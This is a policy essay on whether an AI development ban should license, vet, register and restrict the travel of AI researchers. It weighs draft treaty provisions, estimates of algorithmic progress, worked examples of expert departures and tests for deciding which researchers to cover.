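# Licensing, vetting and movement controls on AI researchers under a development ban

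## What a ban on AI development would ask of researchers

A development ban is a law or treaty that forbids building AI systems above a set level of capability, autonomy or training scale. A government enforcing one would probably start with hardware, because the most capable systems need thousands of specialized chips and only a few companies make them. It could also impose personnel controls on the people who know how to build these systems, which means registering and vetting them, licensing their work, limiting what they share and restricting their travel. Governments already use such controls on people who work with nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and export-controlled technology. Whether they belong in a ban on AI is unsettled, and the best-developed proposals include them only in part.

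### Why a ban would reach research at all

Progress in AI comes from computing power, data and algorithms (the methods by which a system learns and runs). Better algorithms come mostly from research, so systems would go on improving if a ban held computing power fixed but did not restrict research.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, presents a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone knows how to do it safely. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

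A fixed limit of this kind becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate by Anson Ho and others that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s, an Nvidia data-center chip, outside monitored facilities. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s need about two years to perform 10^24 operations and about a week to perform 10^22. At a threefold improvement each year, algorithms would make up that hundredfold difference in a little over four years. A system that would take 16 unmonitored H100s two years to train when the treaty took effect would then take the same 16 chips about a week.

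The threefold trend comes from years of open and well-funded work, and it would surely slow once investors left. But progress is uneven. Ho and his coauthors credit the transformer, the design behind current language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in computation, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches outside today's deep learning might need far less computation.

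Chip monitoring would also miss much of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Peter Barnett's finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work on fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. The people with the skills to do this research are easier to count, plausibly numbering in the thousands or tens of thousands. This explains the interest in monitoring experts, who may be the scarcest input that can still be watched when the equipment is too small to find. Scher concedes that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project would need only computing power, and watching human experts would not reveal it.

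### What would become illegal

Article VIII of the draft treaty defines restricted research as work that produces better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways to spread training across many sites to escape monitoring, or advances in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, stays unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities. A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body would divide restricted research into banned research, which would have to stop, and controlled research, which could continue with the home state monitoring it and opening it to the division for review.

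The article would bar member states from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research, supplying it with controlled tools or chips, or helping people collaborate on it. Scher and colleagues explain the length of this list with the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second who operates chips in a third. Each of the three states would have to stop its own part. The duties fall on states, but a state could meet them only by passing rules for its residents, so a lecturer who has never trained a large model might break the law by teaching a course on banned research.

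The Research Controls division may also move the boundary between permitted and banned research as conditions change, though researchers may ask the division where it lies. A closely related draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would let the head of its enforcing agency move the boundary immediately when delay poses a security risk. The change could stand for thirty days without a council's approval, and someone halfway through a lawful project would get no notice of it.

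In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place, and up to 20 years in prison for anyone who violates or tries to get around either. Sanders and Casar compare that penalty to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what they call the corporate death penalty. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the same 20-year maximum.

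The bill as introduced applies to individuals more broadly than the summary suggests. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, and the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. The first trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's writer, a critic of the bill, notes that its sponsors describe today's models as able to automate research. If a court agreed, an engineer at a leading AI company could risk prison for working on systems already in use, even without intending to build superintelligence.

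These rules apply to acts and systems, so, as with ordinary criminal law, the state does not need to know who the researchers are until one of them breaks the rules. Personnel controls apply to the researchers themselves, before any violation.

### How authorities would check on people

Article IX of the draft treaty would require each member state to have a domestic agency. The agency would maintain relationships with researchers whose work borders on restricted research, so that they know the rules. It would also punish violations and run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. A researcher who found a much better training method during permitted work, for example, would report it, and the agency would contain it. Scher and colleagues give no scale of penalties, but they think penalties may need to be severe, and they suggest that states explore treating the deliberate pursuit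 of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

International checks would come on top, because neither the United States nor China would trust the other to police itself. The draft offers three:

- American and Chinese officials interview people who once did restricted research or who now work near it, and the researcher's home state may sit in.
- The treaty body monitors the employment status of the same people. The cited precedent is a center that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.
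- American and Chinese auditors work inside selected high-risk organizations, including former AI laboratories.

The first two apply to people because of their past work. Someone who left the field the day the treaty took effect would remain subject to interviews and employment checks, and Article IX sets no end date for this.

Scher's later paper expands the list to 28 mechanisms. Roughly half apply to people, and the rest mainly concern code, chips, data and models. To counter secret projects, the paper proposes rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering on known experts, efforts to find unknown ones, interviews, search warrants for homes and computers, polygraphs, and sting operations in which officials pose as recruiters for an illegal project. Under an agreement, people and organizations that pose a significant risk of doing banned research would probably have to declare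 themselves to the authorities and accept monitoring. These requirements could include inspectors' software on work devices, review of research plans before work starts and of results before publication, secured workplaces without personal devices, signed statements from several employees that no banned work is under way, and training in the rules.

Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as likely the best tools against secret projects. For declared organizations, Scher prefers automated review of code and of how people use AI models, with a human looking only when the software flags something. This ranking gives limited support to heavy controls on individuals.

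In the same paper, Scher guesses that criminalization would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If it is about right, most researchers would have stopped because the work was illegal and the money gone, and the controls would be aimed at those who had already decided to break the law and were least likely to declare themselves. A domestic agency would also be of little use against a secret project run by its own government, which is one of the three threats Scher has in mind. Only foreign interviewers, foreign intelligence and whistleblowers offer an independent view of such a project.

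Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use the mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do damage through clumsy rules. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk, while some of the other mechanisms would need extremely careful design. Scher and colleagues had acknowledged a similar problem with the treaty, listing the tracking of researchers among the elements open to authoritarian abuse. They replied that an unchecked race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That may be true, but it only bears on whether to have a ban, not on whether the ban should track researchers closely or rely on chips, code review and informants.

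### The ladder of personnel controls

Neither Articles VIII, IX and X of the draft treaty nor Scher's catalog includes security clearances, individual licenses to do AI research or travel bans. The summary that Sanders and Casar released before the bill's full text mentions no licensing, vetting or travel rules for individuals.

The draft treaty does more to protect movement than to restrict it. Article X forbids states to retaliate against whistleblowers, and it lists restriction of movement as a form of retaliation. States would also offer whistleblowers asylum and safe-conduct papers. The closest provision to a movement control is a power to inspect people and vehicles leaving a suspected site in the hours before an inspection team enters. A country that added a general exit ban for AI experts would therefore block some of the people Article X is meant to help leave.

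Stricter enforcement would require adding the missing controls. The table lists them roughly by how far they intrude on a person's life. A covered person is anyone subject to these controls.

| Control | Definition | Nearest counterpart in the two MIRI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A duty to tell an authority who one is and what work one does, with no permission needed | Scher: high-risk researchers declare themselves |
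| License | Permission that a person, project or institution must hold before doing a given kind of work | Scher: review of research plans before work begins |
| Vetting | A check on a person's background and conduct before and during access to sensitive work | Scher: interviews and polygraphs, aimed at finding violations |
| Sharing limits | Rules on what a covered person may tell, teach or publish, and to whom | Scher and colleagues: no teaching or publishing of banned research |
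| Exit permit | Approval that a covered person must obtain before each trip abroad | None |
| Exit ban | An order that stops a named person or class of persons from leaving a country | None |

Some of these controls have stricter forms. Vetting can become a personnel reliability program, which keeps checking the health, conduct and loyalty of people with access to dangerous materials for as long as they have it. Limits on sharing can also apply within a country, as in the American rule on "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. A government need not adopt the controls in order of strictness, but the stricter ones depend on the milder ones. For example, border officers cannot stop experts from leaving without a list of who they are.

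Anyone designing these controls has to weigh what they add to a ban against the harms they cause. Limits on teaching and publishing restrict the academic freedom of people who have done nothing wrong, and vague boundaries may lead cautious researchers to drop lawful work that sits near the line. The controls could also drive experts to countries that have not joined the ban or do not enforce it. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that if the United States and China stopped development without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years. Experts who moved there to escape controls would shorten that time.

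The third drawback is a watched technical class, a group of experts whom the state keeps under lasting observation because of what they know. Experts keep their knowledge after they leave their jobs, so the state still has reason to watch them, and the concern with former researchers in Article IX already suggests this. Exit bans clearly show the conflict with the second drawback. They are the most direct way to keep experts from moving to a state outside the ban, but they require the government to keep identifying and tracking those experts for as long as it fears they will leave.

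## Judging whether controlling experts would slow AI development

Keeping an AI researcher at home slows a rival only if the rival cannot get the same knowledge some other way. Personnel controls do not stop papers, code and stolen files from crossing a border. They are more likely to limit the spread of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing or from one another and never fully write down. An engineer who has supervised many large training runs may recognize from a small wobble in the error curve that a run is about to fail, yet be unable to write instructions that would teach a newcomer to do the same. A rival who wants that skill has to hire the engineer, hire someone the engineer taught, or spend the time and computing power to learn it independently.

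### Secrets that fit in a sentence

Some of the most valuable knowledge in AI is explicit rather than tacit. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published advice on how a developer with more computing power should divide it between a larger model and more training data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that this advice put too little into data and that model and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that by 2023 the correction had reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7. A researcher who knew the rule before publication could have told it to a rival over the telephone in one sentence.

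Finding the rule was much harder than repeating it. Kaplan's group went wrong partly because its experiments were small, which is a common problem. Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas do well in small tests and then disappoint in large ones. Experience ought to count most in deciding which ideas deserve an expensive test. Papers are least likely to teach this skill, since they mostly describe what worked.

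Much of the know-how behind current models is already public. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 published advances used in DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time. DeepSeek's own staff had developed only 5 of them. If anything, this overstates DeepSeek's share, because developers tend to cite their own colleagues. The company could learn about the other 12 from published papers without recruiting their inventors.

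Personnel controls come too late to contain published knowledge, but they could still protect what companies have not published. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) observe that companies increasingly keep their training methods secret for commercial reasons, and they judge that these secrets are poorly secured. Scher adds that such secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure. Unpublished knowledge probably includes both short facts that any employee could take elsewhere and working judgment that belongs to a team, and personnel controls have very different chances of containing each.

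### Cheap to discover, expensive to use

A person who takes an idea abroad also needs computers to use it. The earlier finding that about half of past advances needed less than eight H100s comes from Barnett's study of the hardware behind 36 improvements in the early, most computation-heavy stage of training. For each improvement, Barnett used the original paper to add up the operations in its experiments and estimate the capacity of the machines.

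The transformer's inventors trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight P100s, an older Nvidia chip. By Barnett's figures, that machine had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100, and the experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations, 1/250 of the amount at which monitoring would begin under the draft treaty. No plausible chip inspectorate would have noticed these experiments. A quarter of the 36 advances needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a model.

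These figures cover only the experiments that reached a final paper. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier work each paper built on, much of the later testing at scale, and everything that closed companies never published. The advances therefore took more computation than the figures show, though researchers short of chips would also have found ways to use less. Among advances that needed non-trivial computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware used roughly doubled each year. If both trends continue, the median advance in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, which is the draft treaty's limit for any training run. Chip monitoring would then catch much of the research that it would have missed in 2017, which would weaken the argument for watching researchers because their equipment can't be found.

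Size matters more when it comes to using an advance. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and others that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components saved less than a factor of two, and the combined saving was not simply the product of the individual savings. A modern transformer showed a 7.9-fold saving over the LSTM, the design that came before it, where the individual results had predicted 21.7-fold.

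They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. When they extrapolated to 2023 levels of computing power, it reached several hundredfold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together made up 88% of the progress they could account for. Both mainly benefit developers with a great deal of computing power.

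The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and frontier models have vastly more, so the pattern may not hold at that scale. If it does, the damage a departing researcher does depends heavily on the destination. A researcher could multiply the value of every chip owned by a company with a large data center in a state outside the ban, but would bring little to a few friends with a dozen chips. This suggests that a government with limited means should worry less about how many experts leave than about whether they are going somewhere with computing power. Chip controls abroad and personnel controls at home would also partly substitute for one another.

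The finding also suggests that an estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year may be too high for a group confined to small clusters, although the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would allow far larger models than Gundlach and colleagues tested. Other estimates are higher, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. With so wide a range, nobody can say with much confidence how many years a ban would gain by slowing research, or how much of that gain would come from controlling researchers.

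### How long a lead lasts

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, gives a rough idea of how long knowledge stays exclusive today. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after a public closed model first reached a given score on a common index a major open-weight model with the same score became available. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind when they were released.

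Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The gap may be wider than these estimates. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private tests, which are harder for developers to prepare for. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

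Published papers, hired staff, theft, training on a rival's outputs and independent discovery would all produce the same lag, so this evidence doesn't show how the followers caught up. Still, the lag suggests a limit on what personnel controls at the leading companies could achieve if the rest of the world carried on. Even perfect control over their staff could not protect a lead for longer than it takes others to work out the methods, and others currently seem to be months behind. Scher and colleagues similarly estimated in 2025 that if America paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

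Secrets now lose their value quickly because well-funded competitors keep rediscovering them. If a ban covering both countries stopped most of those competitors, an unpublished method could stay valuable for years, and so could the people who remember it. States outside the ban would then have more reason to recruit each expert, which would strengthen the case for personnel controls. But the controls would also be more burdensome, because the government would have to guard the same secret for much longer.

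Controls on experts cannot restrict the models already released. The weights of the largest open models, the numbers that a model learns in training, total about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Someone who has a model does not necessarily know how to train a better one, and until recently much of experts' importance came from having that knowledge.

### When AI systems do the research

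Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's research its Claude models perform. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

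Claude both gathered and graded the evidence, so the exact percentage warrants some caution. Outside evidence points in the same direction. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

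The best argument for controlling experts rests on their judgment, so it matters whether AI systems are acquiring that judgment too. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. One company's internal test cannot settle the question, and choosing the next step within a session is easier than choosing a research program. But personnel controls would be meant to keep this sort of skill in the country, and a model that has it can be copied.

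Scher warns that once AI systems can do the research, a secret project could manage without human experts. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett similarly expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips in a single cluster can run it. A state outside the ban that obtained a research-capable model would not need to persuade researchers to emigrate.

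How soon this could happen depends on whether research skill spreads as fast as general ability. If it does, models close to those Anthropic was using in the summer of 2026 could be available for download within months, at least if Anthropic had also released those models. A government worried about this would do better to keep such models from being built or released than to stop their makers from traveling. Scher suggests, for example, that an agreement could cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research skill. The tests are the weakest part of this proposal because nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

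AI development still needs people. In August 2026 they still supervised all the measured work at Anthropic, and a rival using a less capable model would presumably need more human help. As long as the work requires both people and AI, an expert with good AI tools can do what used to take several people. Each departure therefore weakens the ban more, and a rival can manage with a smaller team.

Scher notes that published work conflicts on whether computing power limits research more than labor does. If a shortage of chips for experiments is holding research back, adding researchers, whether AI or human, would speed it up only a little. Someone who doubts for this reason that automation will accelerate research should also doubt that personnel controls would slow it much. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

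### What criminal law might achieve by itself

Personnel controls would add to a criminal prohibition, which might by itself cause most of the slowdown. Scher guesses, from general reasoning about deterrence, that the prohibition would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. Restricted research would become illegal and disreputable, and could be punished with prison. People and companies usually obey such laws, partly because they fear being caught, a point for which Scher cites work by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. Investors would withdraw for the same reason. These are good grounds for expecting a large fall, but Scher offers no comparable case from which to calculate its size.

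The guess is also about effort, and progress might not fall in proportion. If 20,000 people now work on frontier methods, in line with Scher's rough count of tens of thousands, the remaining effort would equal that of 200 to 2,000 full-time researchers. Even 200 good researchers could run a serious project if they worked in one place with a large supply of chips. They would achieve much less if they were scattered and in hiding, with no way to publish or recruit openly. Scher expects rogue academics and poorly funded groups to progress slowly, unless one of them finds an entirely new approach.

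According to Scher, where the outcome falls between 1% and 10% depends on how credible enforcement is. That tenfold difference is probably the most that personnel controls could affect inside a country that enforces the ban. They would do so mainly by raising the chance of detection, which whistleblowers or code review might do more cheaply. Researchers who leave are a separate problem, because the threat of prison deters them much less once they live under a government that wants their help.

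### Five hundred people who know a secret

A worked example shows what limits on departure can and cannot do. Suppose 500 people know an unpublished training method, and each has a 1% chance of moving to a state outside the ban in any given year. The 1% is an assumption, and migration studies could supply a better figure. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all 500 stay for the year is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The chance that at least one leaves is therefore over 99%, even though the expected number of departures is only five (500 × 0.01).

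If the method is something like the Chinchilla rule, it is almost certain to leak. One person can explain it in an afternoon, and four more arrivals add nothing. To bring the yearly chance of a leak below 10%, the government would have to cut each person's chance of leaving to about 1 in 4,700. Even that would not be enough, because any of the 500 could send the method in a message from home.

If the rival needs a working team of 20, because the knowledge is tacit and spread across specialists, then at a departure rate of 1% a year the chance that 20 or more people leave in the first year is less than one in a million. Twenty departures would be expected to take about four years. The table shows what happens if controls make departures rarer.

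| Yearly chance that each person leaves | Chance that at least one leaves in the first year | Expected departures in the first year | Years until 20 departures are expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 5 | 4 |
| 0.2% | 63% | 1 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 39% | 0.5 | 41 |
| 0.02% | 10% | 0.1 | about 200 |

Cutting departures fivefold, from 1% to 0.2% a year, barely protects a secret that one person can pass on. The chance of a leak falls to 63% in the first year but reaches 99% within five. The same cut delays the arrival of a full team from four years to twenty, which could matter a great deal for a ban meant to last decades. Controls that let some experts leave can therefore still be useful if the rival needs many people and those people are hard to replace.

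The arithmetic makes the controls look better than they are in one respect, because it treats departures as independent. In practice, colleagues follow one another, and a rival government would try to hire a group that already works well together, as other countries might have done with Soviet weapons experts. A single successful offer could bring ten people at once. But the emigrants might scatter among several countries, and some of them would have quit research altogether. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett also points out that so few people can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret program without anyone noticing. Other states might then have time to apply diplomatic pressure or cut off the rival's supply of chips.

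Local training would erode the advantage more slowly. The calculation assumes that skill comes only from the 500, but an emigrant can teach, and researchers in a state with its own universities and chips can learn from their own failures. One experienced person who arrives early could help everyone else learn faster, so the rival may never need to recruit all 20.

Automation also reduces the number of experts a rival needs. If good AI tools let a team of 5 do what once took 20, a rival could expect to have its team in about one year at the original rate of departure and about five years at the lower rate. Even the strictest exit controls could not restore the lost delay, because software would do the work of the other 15 people.

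## Deciding which researchers to cover

A government that wanted to keep 500 experts at home would first have to identify them. Scher calls the people to look for "high-risk researchers", meaning those relatively likely to do significant restricted research because their lawful work resembles it or because they have the expertise and resources. This definition covers roughly the right people, but two officials could disagree about whether the same résumé fits it, so they would need a test based on something they can check, such as an employer, a degree or an access log.

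### How many people there are

The notes to Article IX of the draft treaty give estimates for groups of very different sizes. Scher and colleagues estimated the technical staff of leading companies by adding up the 2,708 contributors that developers named for six models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and 199, 177 and 168 for the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. Anthropic and xAI publish too little about their contributors to be included, so Scher and colleagues raised the estimate to about 5,000 to allow for these two and other companies.

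| Group | Estimate in 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | David Luan, head of an Amazon AI lab, would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists, plus an allowance for missing companies |
| Attendees at top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Conference attendance |
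| Employees of the main chip and hardware companies | About 1 million | Ten companies' headcounts, which sum to 896,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | 8 million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face; 4.8 million students of one online course |

The companies have grown quickly since then. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tetley (2026). These figures include non-technical staff, such as salespeople and lawyers. But if even half of the 9,800 people at the two companies were technical staff, they would account for 4,900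 of the estimated 5,000, leaving only 100 for Google, Meta and all the Chinese companies. The estimate now looks too low, and Scher's figure of tens of thousands for the whole relevant population is safer for planning.

The critical group may not have grown at the same rate, since a company can hire 4,000 people without gaining many who could run a frontier project. Broad lists would therefore cover mostly people who are not critical. If 150 people are critical, a list of 5,000 that includes all of them has about one critical person in 33, and a list of 70,000 conference attendees that includes them all has about one in 467.

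### Six possible tests

**Employer** is the easiest test to apply, because payroll and tax records already show where people work. But it would cover people who don't work on frontier models, such as Anthropic's accountants and, unless the rule named particular divisions, most Google employees. It would also miss university researchers, former employees, and the staff of any company too new to be on the official list.

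Covering people **named as contributors to a frontier model** would exclude accountants, and an official could compile the names from public documents in a few days. But the lists partly reflect how freely each company gives credit. Google named nearly six times as many people for Gemini 1.5 as DeepSeek did for V3, and someone who tested a finished model may be listed with the person who designed its training. The test also misses people at companies that publish no names, and more companies would probably stop publishing them if employees could lose the right to travel by being named.

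A test based on **access to secrets or model weights** would use companies' records of who can open unpublished training methods or copy a model, so officials would depend on companies to keep those records honestly. The test would improve security by giving companies a reason to grant fewer people access. It would cover system administrators who could steal a model but not train one, which makes sense if the worry is theft but not if it is lost expertise. It would miss people who do important work in the open, such as the outsiders who developed most of the published advances in DeepSeek-V3.

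Officials could try to identify experts by **skill or degree**. Diplomas are easy to check, but a rule based on computer science degrees would cover vast numbers of people who write ordinary business software and miss anyone who learned without a degree. An exam could measure basic knowledge, but it would be much harder to design one that tests judgment about which small experiments deserve a large training run.

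A test based on **current activity** comes closest to what a ban forbids, so in principle it wrongly includes few people. It is hard to apply because officials must either trust researchers' declarations or monitor their work, and someone running a secret project is unlikely to declare it. The test also misses experts who have changed jobs.

**Access to large computing clusters** would be a fairly easy criterion to check. The draft treaty gives states 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s and requires updates at least every 90 days, and their operators could supply lists of users. Many of those users would be climate scientists or drug researchers with no interest in building better general-purpose AI. The criterion would also miss much of the work behind new algorithms, which often needs only a few chips.

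### Five people and three tests

Suppose a development ban took effect a year ago, and an official is considering five invented people:

- A pretraining engineer used to run large training jobs at a leading AI company. The company now only serves its existing models, and the engineer helps customers use them.
- A professor of optimization designs mathematical methods that could let neural networks learn with less computation, and has never worked for an AI company.
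- A doctoral student uses a published model to read chest X-rays. During an internship two summers ago, the student could open a leading company's training code.
- A chip designer works on reducing the power that AI chips consume, which the authorities allow under monitoring.
- A retired lab employee led the training of a frontier model and left the field three years ago.

The employer test covers anyone who now works for a company on an official list of AI developers. The access test covers anyone who had access to such a company's unpublished training methods or model weights in the past five years. The activity test covers anyone now doing controlled research or closely related work.

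| Person | Employer test | Access test | Activity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining engineer | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Professor of optimization | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Doctoral student | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Chip designer | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Retired lab employee | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

No one meets both the access test and the activity test, so no one meets all three. The activity test misses the engineer and the retired employee, who know the most about training a frontier model, because neither still does that work. The access test covers both, but under it the student who once opened some code counts the same as the person who led a training run. An official could require a minimum period of access or a senior role, though this would take more judgment and cause more disputes.

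Covering anyone who meets any of the tests would bring in all five people, but the same controls would not suit them all. The professor and the chip designer might cross into banned research in their current work, so reviewing their plans could be useful. There is less reason to stop the professor from emigrating, since much of what the professor knows is in journals. The retired employee has no current work to review, and the only concern is what that person could teach a rival. This suggests using an activity test for registration and licenses and a separate access test for limits on sharing and travel.

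Chip designers may not need individual coverage. Article VIII restricts the design of better AI chips, but Scher and colleagues suggest that monitoring semiconductor companies might be cheaper than monitoring their employees. A few rogue programmers might make progress with a small cluster, but rogue chip engineers would need their own factory, which a small group would struggle to build.

### How existing rules draw the line

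American nuclear secrecy law is based on the information involved, which is secret by default even if a private citizen works it out independently. American biosecurity law is based on the material and applies to people with access to listed pathogens and toxins. China's 2026 travel list is reportedly based on the person's importance. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials assess people by their effect on the country's AI ambitions, not only by employer or position, and that there is no official guidance on which roles count.

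A rule based on information would cover the professor as soon as a permitted project produced a much better training method. The professor might not realize that the rule now applied, because methods for training AI overlap with ordinary statistics and software engineering far more than bomb design overlaps with everyday physics.

Access to material is easier to recognize. A laboratory can lock a freezer and record who has the key, and a company can similarly restrict and record access to model weights and computing clusters. But while a microbiologist who gives up the key can no longer reach the pathogen, an engineer who loses access still knows how to train a model. An AI law copied from biosecurity would therefore also need to cover people who had access in the past.

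Selecting researchers by importance would probably come closest to identifying the few hundred people a rival would most like to recruit, since neither a lab badge nor a degree distinguishes them. It is also the easiest standard to abuse, because researchers cannot tell in advance whether they meet it or show that an official applied it wrongly, and a government could add a critic to the list by calling that person important. A safer design would first require past access, which anyone can check, and then require written reasons for treating someone in that group as important.

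### Hard cases

Article IX covers people who previously worked on restricted research, although no such category existed before the ban. Officials would have to apply the new definition to past work, and someone who wrote one paper on faster training in 2019 might qualify. A cutoff of, say, five years would release former researchers whose knowledge is out of date. But secrets would keep their value for longer the more successful the ban was, which would weaken the case for releasing these researchers.

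**Students** will supply the field's future experts, but most of them will never do frontier research. Covering them when they enroll would burden all of them because of what a few might do later. Covering them when they join a controlled project is more precise, and a student who had fair warning could choose another topic. However, if people know in advance when restrictions will apply to them, they have a reason to leave before then. Tom's Hardware raises this possibility for Chinese engineers, who might go abroad early in their careers, before they are listed.

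**Safety researchers** are harder to classify because the same method can make a system both safer and more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make AI do what people intend, but the method also made chatbots far more useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) notes that the automated AI researcher the company is trying to build could also work on safety.

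Article VIII protects research on particular applications but has no exemption for safety research as such. An exemption based on stated purpose would encourage every capability team to call its work safety research. An exemption based on effect would require predicting what the research will lead to, which Scher concedes is inherently difficult. A workable rule might cover people who train or modify large models, whatever their purpose, and leave out those who only study existing ones. This rule would still miss some work that advances capabilities, since studying how a model works can suggest how to build a better one.

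**Self-taught people** may have no relevant employer, degree, credited work or access to company secrets. Only the activity and computing tests could cover them, and the computing test would miss anyone using a small private cluster. AI tools are reducing the skill they need to do research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still decide which ideas to pursue, so an amateur with such a tool would need good judgment but much less programming ability.

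Covering all 8 million users of Hugging Face would be a poor way to find these amateurs. The list would be about 1,600 times as long as one of 5,000 company staff, and nearly everyone on it would be harmless. Whistleblowers and limits on the spread of research-capable models are more promising, because neither requires the government to know an amateur's name beforehand.

### Signs of a badly drawn line

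Mass exemptions suggest that a test covers too many people. If officials review a company's system administrators one by one and exempt nine out of ten, they should narrow the rule for system administrators. Exemptions can also hide the problem, because a government may claim that few people face serious restrictions while thousands wait months for an exemption.

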